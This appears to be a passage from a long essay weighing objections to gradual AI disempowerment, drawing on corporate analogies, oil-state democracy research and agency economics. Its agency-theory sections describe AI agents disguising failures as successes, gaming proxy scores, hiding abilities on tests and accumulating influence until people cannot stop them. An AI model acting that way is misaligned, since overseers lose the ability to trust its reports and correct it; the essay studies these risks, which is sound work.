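A story about AI could distract people from other problems even if it is true. Farrell and colleagues write that talk of superintelligent agents "actively distracts from the real problems", but they don't measure whether people who hear about superintelligence care less about anything else. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a similar complaint in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), but he adds that AI's effects could be unlike those of earlier automation. Chiang rejected the more cynical theory that tech companies spread fear of AI on purpose. He said that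 if it were true, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly complacent.

The complaint is fairer as a criticism of wording. The phrase "humans lose control to AI" leaves out the executive who buys the system and the minister who allows it. When a company replaces its staff with AI, the workers lose influence and the owners may well gain some. Kulveit and colleagues don't ignore these people, since they discuss companies that spend their profits on lobbying. But in their story, humans in general end up unable to influence outcomes, and that must include the owners. If the owners stay in charge, the critics are right that this is an old struggle over power in which AI is a new tool.

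### Does the likeness prove anything?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts much of the comparison because he thinks companies and future AI systems are both nonhuman optimizers. In his example, Facebook's employees know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

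Alexander objects to the conclusion Chiang draws from the likeness. Chiang says that fears of superintelligence are probably sincere but reflect the attitudes of technologists, not a real threat. Alexander answers that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that we will never build one. He also thinks that anyone can find such resemblances. For example, one could argue that famous physicists invented black holes in their own image, because they draw money away from other university departments.

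One of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was using fears of AI to write about capitalism. Another reader argued that Chiang's comparison counts against AI being dangerous only if capitalism is safe, and Chiang believes the opposite. This seems right, because if companies are dangerous because they behave like the strawberry picker, we should worry about the strawberry picker too.

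People who think companies are mostly harmless can use the comparison as a reason to worry less about AI. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, does this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022). She says we already live with large, powerful organizations that seek power and do not share human goals, and that people have mostly kept the resulting problems under control. A replying essay, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, points out that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and their history is less reassuring.

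Grace's argument is a better objection to the slow-failure stories than Chiang's. People have lived with markets and bureaucracies for two centuries without permanently losing control of them, which is a reason to start with a low estimate of the risk. How low the estimate should be depends on whether AI changes whatever kept those institutions in check.

### What the people inside can do

In his reply to Chiang, Alexander calls companies optimizers, not superintelligences. He had already argued in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015) that groups such as corporations do not qualify as superintelligences. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, discusses the same question in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can.) He agrees that companies outperform individuals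 when they can divide up the work, as when SpaceX designs better rockets than any single engineer could. But adding people helps much less when the task is to have one very good idea.

Miles illustrates this with a simple model in which each person's ideas have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and the company always picks the best one. The best idea averages about 150 with 100 people, but only about 165 with 1,000. Miles gives lower figures, but they flatten out in the same way. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers have to recognize the best one. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that an expert commentator first took for a mistake. A company of human Go players would probably have rejected that move.

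Companies are also slow to react. They can do a huge amount of work in a year, but no step can go faster than the person doing it. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly argues that no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control companies at all.

The people inside an institution also restrain it. A manager who wants to dump chemicals in a river needs engineers, drivers and accountants to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or call a reporter. Workers can strike. Even obedient officials get tired and go home, which limits how many citizens an office can harass in a day.

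Stross and Leggett would answer that this restraint is weak, because companies can replace people who object. Stross compares employees to the cells in a body. They have a serious point, and plenty of people have gone along with terrible orders. But the replacement is another person, who can also refuse, and a company cannot easily replace everyone at once unless AI can do the work. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander considers how this might lead to companies that are themselves automated. The reassuring record of the past two centuries comes from institutions that had people in every department, so it is weaker evidence about institutions that don't.

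AI systems might restrain their owners too. Developers could train the systems to refuse illegal orders, and the systems may leave better records than a clerk would. But the companies and governments that build and buy them decide whether they do this, and the critics distrust those institutions.

### What would differ in practice

If AI adds nothing new, the laws that restrain ordinary companies should work about as well on highly automated ones. Regulators should uncover fraud about as often, and stop it about as quickly, at an insurer with 50 employees and heavy use of AI as at one with 5,000 employees and the same revenue. If misconduct lasts much longer at automated companies, that would count against this version of the objection, although researchers would have to rule out other differences between the companies as the cause.

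Whistleblower laws, for example, protect employees who report wrongdoing, so they protect nobody in a department without employees. Someone who thinks AI adds nothing new could leave these laws as they are, while someone who thinks it removes a safeguard would want a substitute, such as giving inspectors access to the AI systems' records or requiring certain decisions to be approved by a person who has the power to refuse.

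Critics and believers would support many of the same measures, including limits on lobbying and faster regulators. They might disagree about antitrust. Chiang saw market dominance as the main danger, and someone who agrees with him would want to break up the largest technology companies or at least make them face more competition. But competition is the first of Clarke's routes to lock-in. Splitting one dominant company into five rivals would reduce its owners' power, but it could make each of the five more afraid of falling behind if it kept people in charge.

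## The reply that institutions serve people because they need them

Companies and governments have treated people terribly at times, but so far they have always needed people to run them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of why institutions serve people as well as they do, an effect they call implicit alignment. This argument is also their best answer to critics who think these stories describe only capitalism and bureaucracy, because AI could end institutions' dependence on people.

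Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A clerk who lost her job to a calculator could still find work deciding which sums to do and what the results meant. If AI does the sums and makes those decisions too, there may be no better job for her to move to.

### What people supply now

In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people both earn wages and spend them. A shopper can buy coffee because thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew it, and she can pay for it because someone wants her work. If nobody wants her work, she loses her wages, and companies lose a reason to make what she wants. She also can't threaten to strike, and a boycott by people with little money would put little pressure on companies. Companies could still prosper by selling to the owners of AI or to one another.

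Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. In that model, workers could do well until shortly before employers stopped needing them.

Governments need people's taxes, and they need cooperation to collect them, since no country has enough inspectors to force everyone to pay.

Soldiers and officials restrain governments more directly. A ruler who mistreats the families his soldiers come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while someone else overthrows him. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may quietly fail to enforce a cruel rule. Rulers might prefer obedient AI systems because they would not build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grow.

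All of this assumes that institutions treat people well largely because they need them. History supports that only in part.

### Did need bring schools and votes?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They say that even autocracies had to invest in education, and that this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

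The political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022), whose work they cite on this point, found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary education after civil wars, and argued that they did so to teach obedience. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the central government expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. This is still a kind of dependence, because rulers have no reason to teach obedience to people who can't threaten them. But the rulers wanted order more than skilled workers, and a government that could keep order with AI might not need the schools.

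The history of voting rights is also mixed. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after a war in which many men who couldn't vote had fought. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War, when campaigners argued that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote. But military need can't explain why women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893, and economic need doesn't explain why Swiss women, who worked and paid taxes, couldn't vote in national elections until 1971.

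Slavery is the hardest case for the theory. Plantation owners in the American South depended almost entirely on enslaved people's work and got it through violence. In several Gulf monarchies today, foreigners do most of the work and have few rights, while the state provides generously for its citizens. So being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. This claim is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues make, but it is hardly more comforting, because people whose work nobody needs cannot protect themselves by withholding it.

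### States that live on oil

No society has ever stopped needing people, so the nearest test is a state that needs their taxes less. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents, which are payments for something valuable it happens to own, such as oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) takes its definition from earlier work on the Middle East: foreigners pay the rents, the money goes straight to the state, and only a few people help to produce it.

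Such a government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to ask how it spends their money. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, keep independent organizations from forming, and pay for a larger security force.

Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its oil exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP. He adjusted for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier score. Oil alone lowered the score of a state as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This fits the theory well, because farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

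Ross found weaker support for the tax explanation. When he took account of how much revenue came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%. Tax levels also stopped predicting democracy after two or three years. He calls this a crude test, but it suggests that taxes explain a fairly small part of oil's effect.

### Does oil weaken democracy?

Kuwait and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can mislead. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed the same countries over time instead. They calculated how much government revenue came from oil or minerals in ten major exporters, in some cases back to the early nineteenth century. They also looked for similar countries without the resource, such as Colombia, which was about as poor and authoritarian as Venezuela when Venezuela discovered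 oil in 1917. They found that dependence on resources neither helped nor harmed democracy.

Their published 2011 article, which used data from 1800 to 2006, also found no sign that oil hurt democracy. In a footnote to his own article, Ross reported that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the 2011 data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, so the first century of data could show very little. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry and took the money themselves.

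From 1940 to 1980, states with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, states without oil did so more than twice as often as states with it. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross allowed for fixed differences between countries, and it did not depend on the exact year they chose for the break. Lall, who used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data, also found that oil hurt democracy only after the nationalizations.

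Andersen and Ross also criticized the 2011 article for counting 45 of 53 resource-rich states as helped or unaffected. It had done so largely because most of them had become more democratic, but states without oil had made much more progress toward democracy over the same period.

Ross was defending his own earlier finding, so support from other methods is useful. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy, 2019) estimates oil's effects on a country using the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations where oil can form, because governments cannot choose their geology. It finds that oil reduced both democracy and tax revenue, although the effect on democracy was weaker after adjusting for the Muslim share of the population in 1950.

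Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the general trend would predict. For countries whose production peaked after 1980, the difference was about 13 points. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests became more common, as the theory predicts.

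The resource curse still has serious doubters. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers have mistaken particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. In Ross's 2001 data, allowing for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reduced the effect of oil by about 40% but did not remove it.

Oil money has probably helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. But this evidence is about autocracies that failed to become democracies. Gradual disempowerment threatens people in today's democracies only if it makes those democracies stop serving their citizens, and researchers agree much less about how oil affects existing democracies.

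### Norway and what it had before oil

Norway is the obvious counterexample, because it stayed a democracy even though fuel exports were worth about 13% of its GDP in 1995, a larger share than Iran's most recent figure at the time. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) reports that the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl credited the capable state Norway had before the oil, which could settle disputes through routine procedures and correct its mistakes. Norway was also already rich, so its government did not badly need a new source of money.

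Other evidence also suggests that the starting point matters. In Ross's model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people would lower the country's democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Cassidy found the largest damage in countries that had placed few limits on their rulers between 1950 and 1965.

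Bhavnani and colleagues found something similar within Brazil, which divides offshore oil money among local governments by a fixed formula. They studied 939 municipalities over four elections. Where institutions were weak, a large increase in oil money (one standard deviation) raised a mayor's chance of reelection by about 6.5 percentage points, apparently because mayors spent it on jobs and campaigns. The increase made no clear difference where institutions were strong.

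Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics either, according to Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*.

This supports the view that institutions will keep serving people they no longer need, because a rich democracy that starts living on AI profits would look more like Norway than like Angola.

The Brazilian evidence is ambiguous, however, because Bhavnani and colleagues measured the strength of institutions mainly by how much tax a municipality already collected. Their result could mean that good institutions control mayors, or that mayors behave better when they rely on local taxpayers. A second measure, the number of local councils that oversee services, gave similar results, though the researchers advise caution about this measure.

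Norway shows that a democracy can survive an oil windfall. But Norwegians went on working, paying taxes and serving in the army after the oil arrived, so their government never stopped needing them. Norway's example therefore can't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' work.

### Pensioners and property

Critics can point out that institutions already serve some people whose work they don't need. Pensioners are the best example. Most have stopped working, yet governments pay them, and politicians compete for their votes. Laws, property rights and a shared belief that old people deserve support seem to be enough to keep the payments going. If this can work for a fifth of the population, perhaps it can work for everyone, with people living on shares in AI companies or on public payments.

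Pensioners, though, live in a society that other people run. Workers have parents and expect to grow old, so they have their own reasons to defend pensions. The judges, police officers and clerks who enforce a pensioner's rights are people too. Nobody knows how well those rights would hold up if everyone were in the pensioner's position.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep a good income for a time through investments or public payments. They worry that if the state hands out most of the money, it gains power over the people who depend on that money just as it stops needing them. They also note that governments have seized property and revoked rights before. Their argument shows that governments would have one less reason not to do this again, not that they would do it.

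Voting is harder to dismiss, because a president who needs votes to stay in office has to care about voters, whether or not the economy needs them. But someone has to make a losing president leave, and today that partly depends on soldiers and officials who would refuse to work for a president who ignored the result. If AI systems did those jobs, removing the president would depend on whom the systems obeyed.

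### How far the comparison with oil goes

Oil states are a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because these states still need people for almost everything except revenue. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil money on the military. In 1978 the oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have faced a strike or lost the army's support.

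In other ways, oil may be the more dangerous source of money. It often enriched governments that already had few limits on their power. AI profits would probably go first to private companies, many of them in countries with working courts and elections, and governments would have to tax those profits. That might leave governments dependent on the companies instead of on their citizens, which is a different problem from Kuwait's.

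Oil also runs out. Andersen and colleagues studied 36 countries and found that 33 had become more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked, when government revenue was generally falling. Income from AI might never fall in the same way.

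## The objection from the economics of hired agents

Anyone who hires help faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The agent, who does the work, has different interests from the principal, who hired them, and knows things the principal doesn't, including some of how the work is done. In his 2019 blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used the large literature on this problem to criticize Christiano's story.

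### Hanson's argument

Hanson's main concept is agency rent, the amount a hired agent earns beyond the cost of the work because the employer cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Even an agent who earns no rent may deliver less than the employer wanted. Hanson expects both the rent and this shortfall to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of activity. If AI lets people do twice as much, they may lose twice as much to their agents but also keep twice as much. Hanson reads Christiano as claiming that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that better AI would leave people catastrophically worse off.

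Hanson knew of nothing in the economics literature showing that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. But their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses still tend to be modest.

Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing advisers to manage a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with cleverer advisers, and Hanson suspects the child would do better. A foolish treasurer can ruin a kingdom without stealing anything. Hanson concludes that the burden of argument falls on people who think AI agents differ radically from the agents economists have studied.

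### A small model of agency rent

Suppose an employer hires an agent for a job that succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if the agent shirks. Hard work costs the agent 10, and shirking costs nothing. The employer sees only whether the job succeeded, so she pays a wage *w* for success and nothing for failure. The agent will work hard only if

0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w*, which means *w* ≥ 10 / (0.8 − 0.4) = 25.

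At a wage of 25, an agent who works hard expects to earn 0.8 × 25 = 20. The work costs the agent 10, which leaves a rent of 10.

The agent earns this rent because the employer cannot impose fines. If she could pay 15 for success and charge 10 for failure, an agent who worked hard would expect 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, which just covers the cost of the effort. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) also assumes that pay cannot be negative. A human agent may have no money to pay a fine, and it is unclear what fining an AI would mean.

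The agent has to be clever enough to see which choice pays better, but intelligence beyond that doesn't change its rent. A genius and a competent clerk would both earn 10, which fits Hanson's argument well.

Intelligence does matter if it changes the probabilities. Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Midterm Review*, derive a more general formula:

rent = cost of effort / (evidence ratio − 1)

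The evidence ratio is the agent's chance of earning the reward if it works, divided by its chance if it shirks. Here it is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which again gives a rent of 10. As the ratio approaches 1, the rent grows without limit.

### When failure can pass for success

Now suppose the agent can disguise some failures at no cost, so the employer has to pay for whatever looks like success. If half of all failures pass as successes, a hard worker seems to succeed 90% of the time and a shirker 70%. This halves the gap between them, so the wage has to double.

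| Failures that pass for success | Wage needed | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Half | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Nine in ten | 250 | 245 | 235 |
| All | No wage works | n/a | n/a |

In the last row, every job looks successful whatever the agent does. Dütting and colleagues give the general rule that no payment scheme can make an agent choose an action if an easier one produces the same observed results. Christiano's police AI poses this problem if city officials see only the complaint figures.

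But a sensible employer would not pay a rent of 235. Suppose a real success is worth 100 to her. When she can see the true results, hard work earns her 80 − 20 = 60. If half of all failures pass as successes, it earns her only 80 − 45 = 35, so she does better to pay nothing and accept shirked work, which is worth 40. The agent then gets no rent. Even an employer who doesn't know about the disguise, and keeps paying 25 for jobs that always look successful, gets 40 − 25 = 15.

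The employer's losses stay modest because she can always stop paying and the agent can do nothing worse than shirk. The model does not include an agent who could empty her bank account.

Economists have partly dealt with agents whose options the employer doesn't know. In a 2015 result that Dütting and colleagues describe, Gabriel Carroll showed that paying a fixed share of output gives the employer the best guarantee in such cases. Suppose the employer can again see true output and offers the agent 40% of it. Hard work then earns the agent 0.4 × 80 − 10 = 22. The agent will choose something else only if it pays at least 22, so output must be worth at least 55, and the employer keeps at least 33. This holds however clever the agent is, provided the employer is paying for real output and the agent cares only about pay and effort.

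### What the literature leaves out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature in 2020 and asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents. He said it didn't. He expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents and accumulate them until they had more influence than people.

This would be relative disempowerment, which Hanson's scaling argument doesn't rule out. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 8% a year while people's grows by 4%. After about 120 years the AI systems would own half of all wealth, although people would be more than a hundred times richer than at the start.

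For this to happen, the AI systems would have to keep what they earn. Hanson compared them to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence mostly went to their owners. Carlier and Davidson add that a system switched off after each task may have no way to save.

They also thought rents were too narrow a measure of the risk. If an agent spends its wages on a gun and later shoots the employer, the shooting is not part of the rent. Despite consulting several specialists, they found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. They did not explain how they had searched, which matters because they were claiming that such papers are scarce.

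They also complained that results in this field are brittle, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another. Dütting and colleagues report a similar problem with optimal contracts, which are sensitive to small changes in the numbers and sometimes pay the agent less for a better result.

Hanson was not impressed. He said people had made thousands of critiques of economic theory on the grounds that its conclusions depend on assumptions that are often wrong, and that they could make the same criticism of any theory in any field. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had plenty of reason to model this unawareness if it explained many real agency problems that existing models missed.

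He is right that "nobody has modeled this exact case" is too easy an excuse. But the employer's losses in the small model above are modest only because she can stop paying and the agent can do nothing worse than shirk. Christiano's story is about people losing the ability to stop, so this is an objection to a specific assumption that produces the result.

### Deposed child rulers

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered Hanson's example with real monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him in 1483, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, had reigned for 36 days when his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong's third example, China's Guangxu Emperor, is weaker because he was an adult of 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

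A long list of rulers is likely to include children whose advisers betrayed them. Armstrong added that advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too, and a commenter replied that it would be useful to compare how often each happens. If advisers depose children no more often than adults, a wider gap in ability may not make betrayal more likely. Nobody in the discussion offered figures.

Armstrong's argument about institutions doesn't depend on those figures. Economists mostly study employers who can rely on courts and police, whereas a king often had nobody above him to enforce an agreement. Armstrong concluded that Hanson was assuming institutions or rivals would stop AI systems from abusing their position. If AI systems take over much of the work of courts and police, employers will rely on some AI agents to restrain others.

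Armstrong also questioned the appeal to perfectly rational agents, because a model in which every agent is already perfectly rational cannot show what happens when agents get smarter. Economists may have found no harm from smarter agents because hardly any of them looked for it.

### Agency theory applied to AI

Companies now delegate a lot of work to AI agents, and economists have begun to write some of the models that Carlier and Davidson could not find.

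In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study an AI system that can hide an ability by doing badly on a test but cannot fake an ability it lacks. The designer tests the system and then decides what it may do. If more capable systems are also better aligned, she does as well as if she had known the system's abilities and aims. If more capable systems are worse aligned, testing is useless, and the best she can do is give every system the same permissions. So in this model, greater capability can make delegation easier or harder, depending on whether it comes with better alignment.

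Some evidence suggests that greater capability can make matters worse. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on a faulty measure but did worse at the real task.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) shows that better information can also do harm when nobody knows whether an AI is aligned. For example, a treatment might help 50 of 100 patients and hurt the other 50. A doctor who can't tell the two groups apart does no good on average by treating them. An AI that can tell them apart and chooses 50 patients to treat will help all 50 if it is aligned and hurt all 50 if it is misaligned.

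In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) questions Hanson's assumption that losses grow in line with activity. In Pinter's model, companies hand computing capacity to AI agents that pursue both profit and a proxy score, which they can raise by, for example, passing tests without doing the intended job. Each agent diverts capacity to the proxy until diverting more would reduce expected profit by as much as it raised the score.

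Market prices limit this diversion. When agents do less useful work, companies want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin. But diversion also raises the chance of losing part of the whole economy's output. That loss would reduce profits but not proxy scores, so agents have less reason to do useful work. For example, with a 10% chance of losing half of all output, each dollar of profit is worth 95 cents to the agent.

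The same economy can therefore settle in a good state, with little diversion and high consumption, or a bad one, with a lot of diversion and low consumption. A small change could in principle move it from one to the other, which Hanson's scaling argument doesn't allow for. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied only the good state for now, although some adverse scenarios had much larger losses. Asking AI systems how much AI systems will misbehave is a little odd, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory. The economic model also assumes that the agents care about profit, since falling wages would not restrain them otherwise.

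Researchers disagree about whether the usual remedies would work. Incentive pay "has no purchase" on an AI agent, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will be enough either, because AI agents act very quickly, on a large scale, and for reasons people often can't interpret. Bergemann and colleagues are more hopeful about rewards, which may cost a developer nothing and can be as large as she likes. Such rewards could remove the rent in the small model, but the developer would still have to base them on something she can observe.

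Ordinary contract theory does seem to work in some narrow cases. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an automated agent chose which language model to use on math and multiple-choice questions, and an automated employer set the agent's share of the reward. The two used simple learning methods and reached contracts close to those the theory predicted.

### Where the burden of proof falls

Hanson is right that intelligence alone is not a reason to expect catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one needs a further premise, for example that people will be unable to tell real success from apparent success, or unable to stop agents that misbehave. Christiano and those who agree with him have the burden of supporting such a premise.

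But an optimist who relies on the literature has to defend its assumptions too. They are reasonable for a company that can switch off its AI agents and sue their supplier, but much less so for a government whose police and army run on AI, because it may have nobody else to call on if those systems stop obeying.

Hanson also argued that even a severe problem with AI agents would not justify working on it so far in advance. He compared doing so to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. That was a fair point in 2019, but AI agents are now in everyday use, and researchers can study many of the details he wanted to wait for.

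## The objection that societies adapt, and how much time they would have

Hanson's advice to wait for more detail rests partly on the common-sense view that people notice when a new technology hurts them, complain, and change how they use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance as fields that developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. If people do the same with AI, events will depart from slow-failure stories partway through, long before the point where humans lose control.

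### What the stories leave out

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse. He says they leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a response that slows or reverses it, such as a strike against automation or a law passed after an accident.

He thinks people would at least attempt a serious revolt before machines ran their society. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He imagines that AI would set a political bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies against a bloc of people who have lost work or autonomy. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than weavers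 were.

People can also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Jedlička suggests a prediction about AI could instead frighten people into preventing what it predicts. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's worker protections may soften job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. This matters for Kulveit and colleagues' prediction of a global and permanent loss of influence, because one country's bad experience could warn the others. But China is an odd example, because a party that controls both AI and what the public hears about it may well prevent unrest without giving citizens any influence.

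Jedlička is right that the stories say too little about conflict, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check. But conflict doesn't guarantee a correction. In 1812, for example, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. British workers gained unions, safer factories and the vote over the following century, but employers and armies needed them throughout that time.

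Jedlička concedes much of this. He says a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades or even settle a society's path permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well. He thinks events could follow the gradual-disempowerment story for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. His paper is therefore a better argument against a smooth decline than against a permanent one.

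### Dantzig's diet

The critic on the Alignment Forum who questioned Christiano's focus on measurable goals also raised an objection about how people treat new tools. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar (several liters a day in another account). Dantzig removed vinegar, and the next solution included about 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly.

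The critic thinks people usually try a powerful new method on everything, find out where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. For example, people mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, although someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people neglect love and justice, which nobody can reduce to arithmetic.

It's a good example, but Dantzig's problem was unusually easy. He saw the computer's answer before he acted on it, and he knew enough about food to recognize that it was absurd. Nobody was making money from his vinegar, and no rival would have taken his job if he had ignored the computer. Christiano's police AI differs in all of these respects, since residents see only the reassuring figures, officials benefit from them, and a city that switches the system off may look worse than its neighbors.

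### Owning and taxing the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might adapt economically. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

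The same notes suggest that people with money would still shape culture by choosing what to buy. Someone addicted to AI entertainment would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well. A few dozen people run the most powerful governments and AI companies, and if they have truthful AI advisers, they should see their own loss of control coming and agree to stop it. The author guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

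In the comments, Kulveit repeated his worry about dependence on the state, which would have to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. He also doubted that formal ownership would bring control. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over the taxes or how the government spends the money.

Another commenter thought the history of kings supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. Later British kings gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to those three. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than like a gradual loss of power that nobody noticed.

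Both commenters have a point, because rulers can lose power in a fight and keep their titles for centuries afterward. The larger weakness in the notes is that a small group of owners could stay in charge while almost everyone else lost influence. The author accepts this and calls it a serious risk. That outcome would contradict the claim that all of humanity loses control, but it would hardly show that society had adapted.

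The author also tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, people prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to cooperate to change course, but many distrust one another or have convinced themselves that nothing is being lost.

### How slowly AI spreads

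Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect people to have much more time to adapt. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to electricity. In a set of slides based on their work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between an invention and its effects on society. Developers create a new capability and then turn it into useful products. Users learn to work with those products, and finally organizations and laws change. Benefits and harms mostly arrive when people use a system, so companies, regulators and professions can intervene at several points.

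They say that people often confuse access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Surveys found that most American doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but the distinction still matters because a hospital can use AI to type up notes without handing over its medical decisions.

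Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They say the risk of being completely wrong is higher if AI becomes able to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close. That judgment looks weaker now that AI does a growing share of research at leading labs.

Slow adoption also doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI normal. Slow-failure stories require enough adoption eventually, but it doesn't have to be quick.

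The causes of slow adoption can also hinder adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology because the institutions around it are hard to reform. Institutions like these might delay a risky AI system by twenty years. But if the system proved harmful once in place, the same institutions would have to remove it, and they might be just as slow to do so.

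### When one repair weakens another

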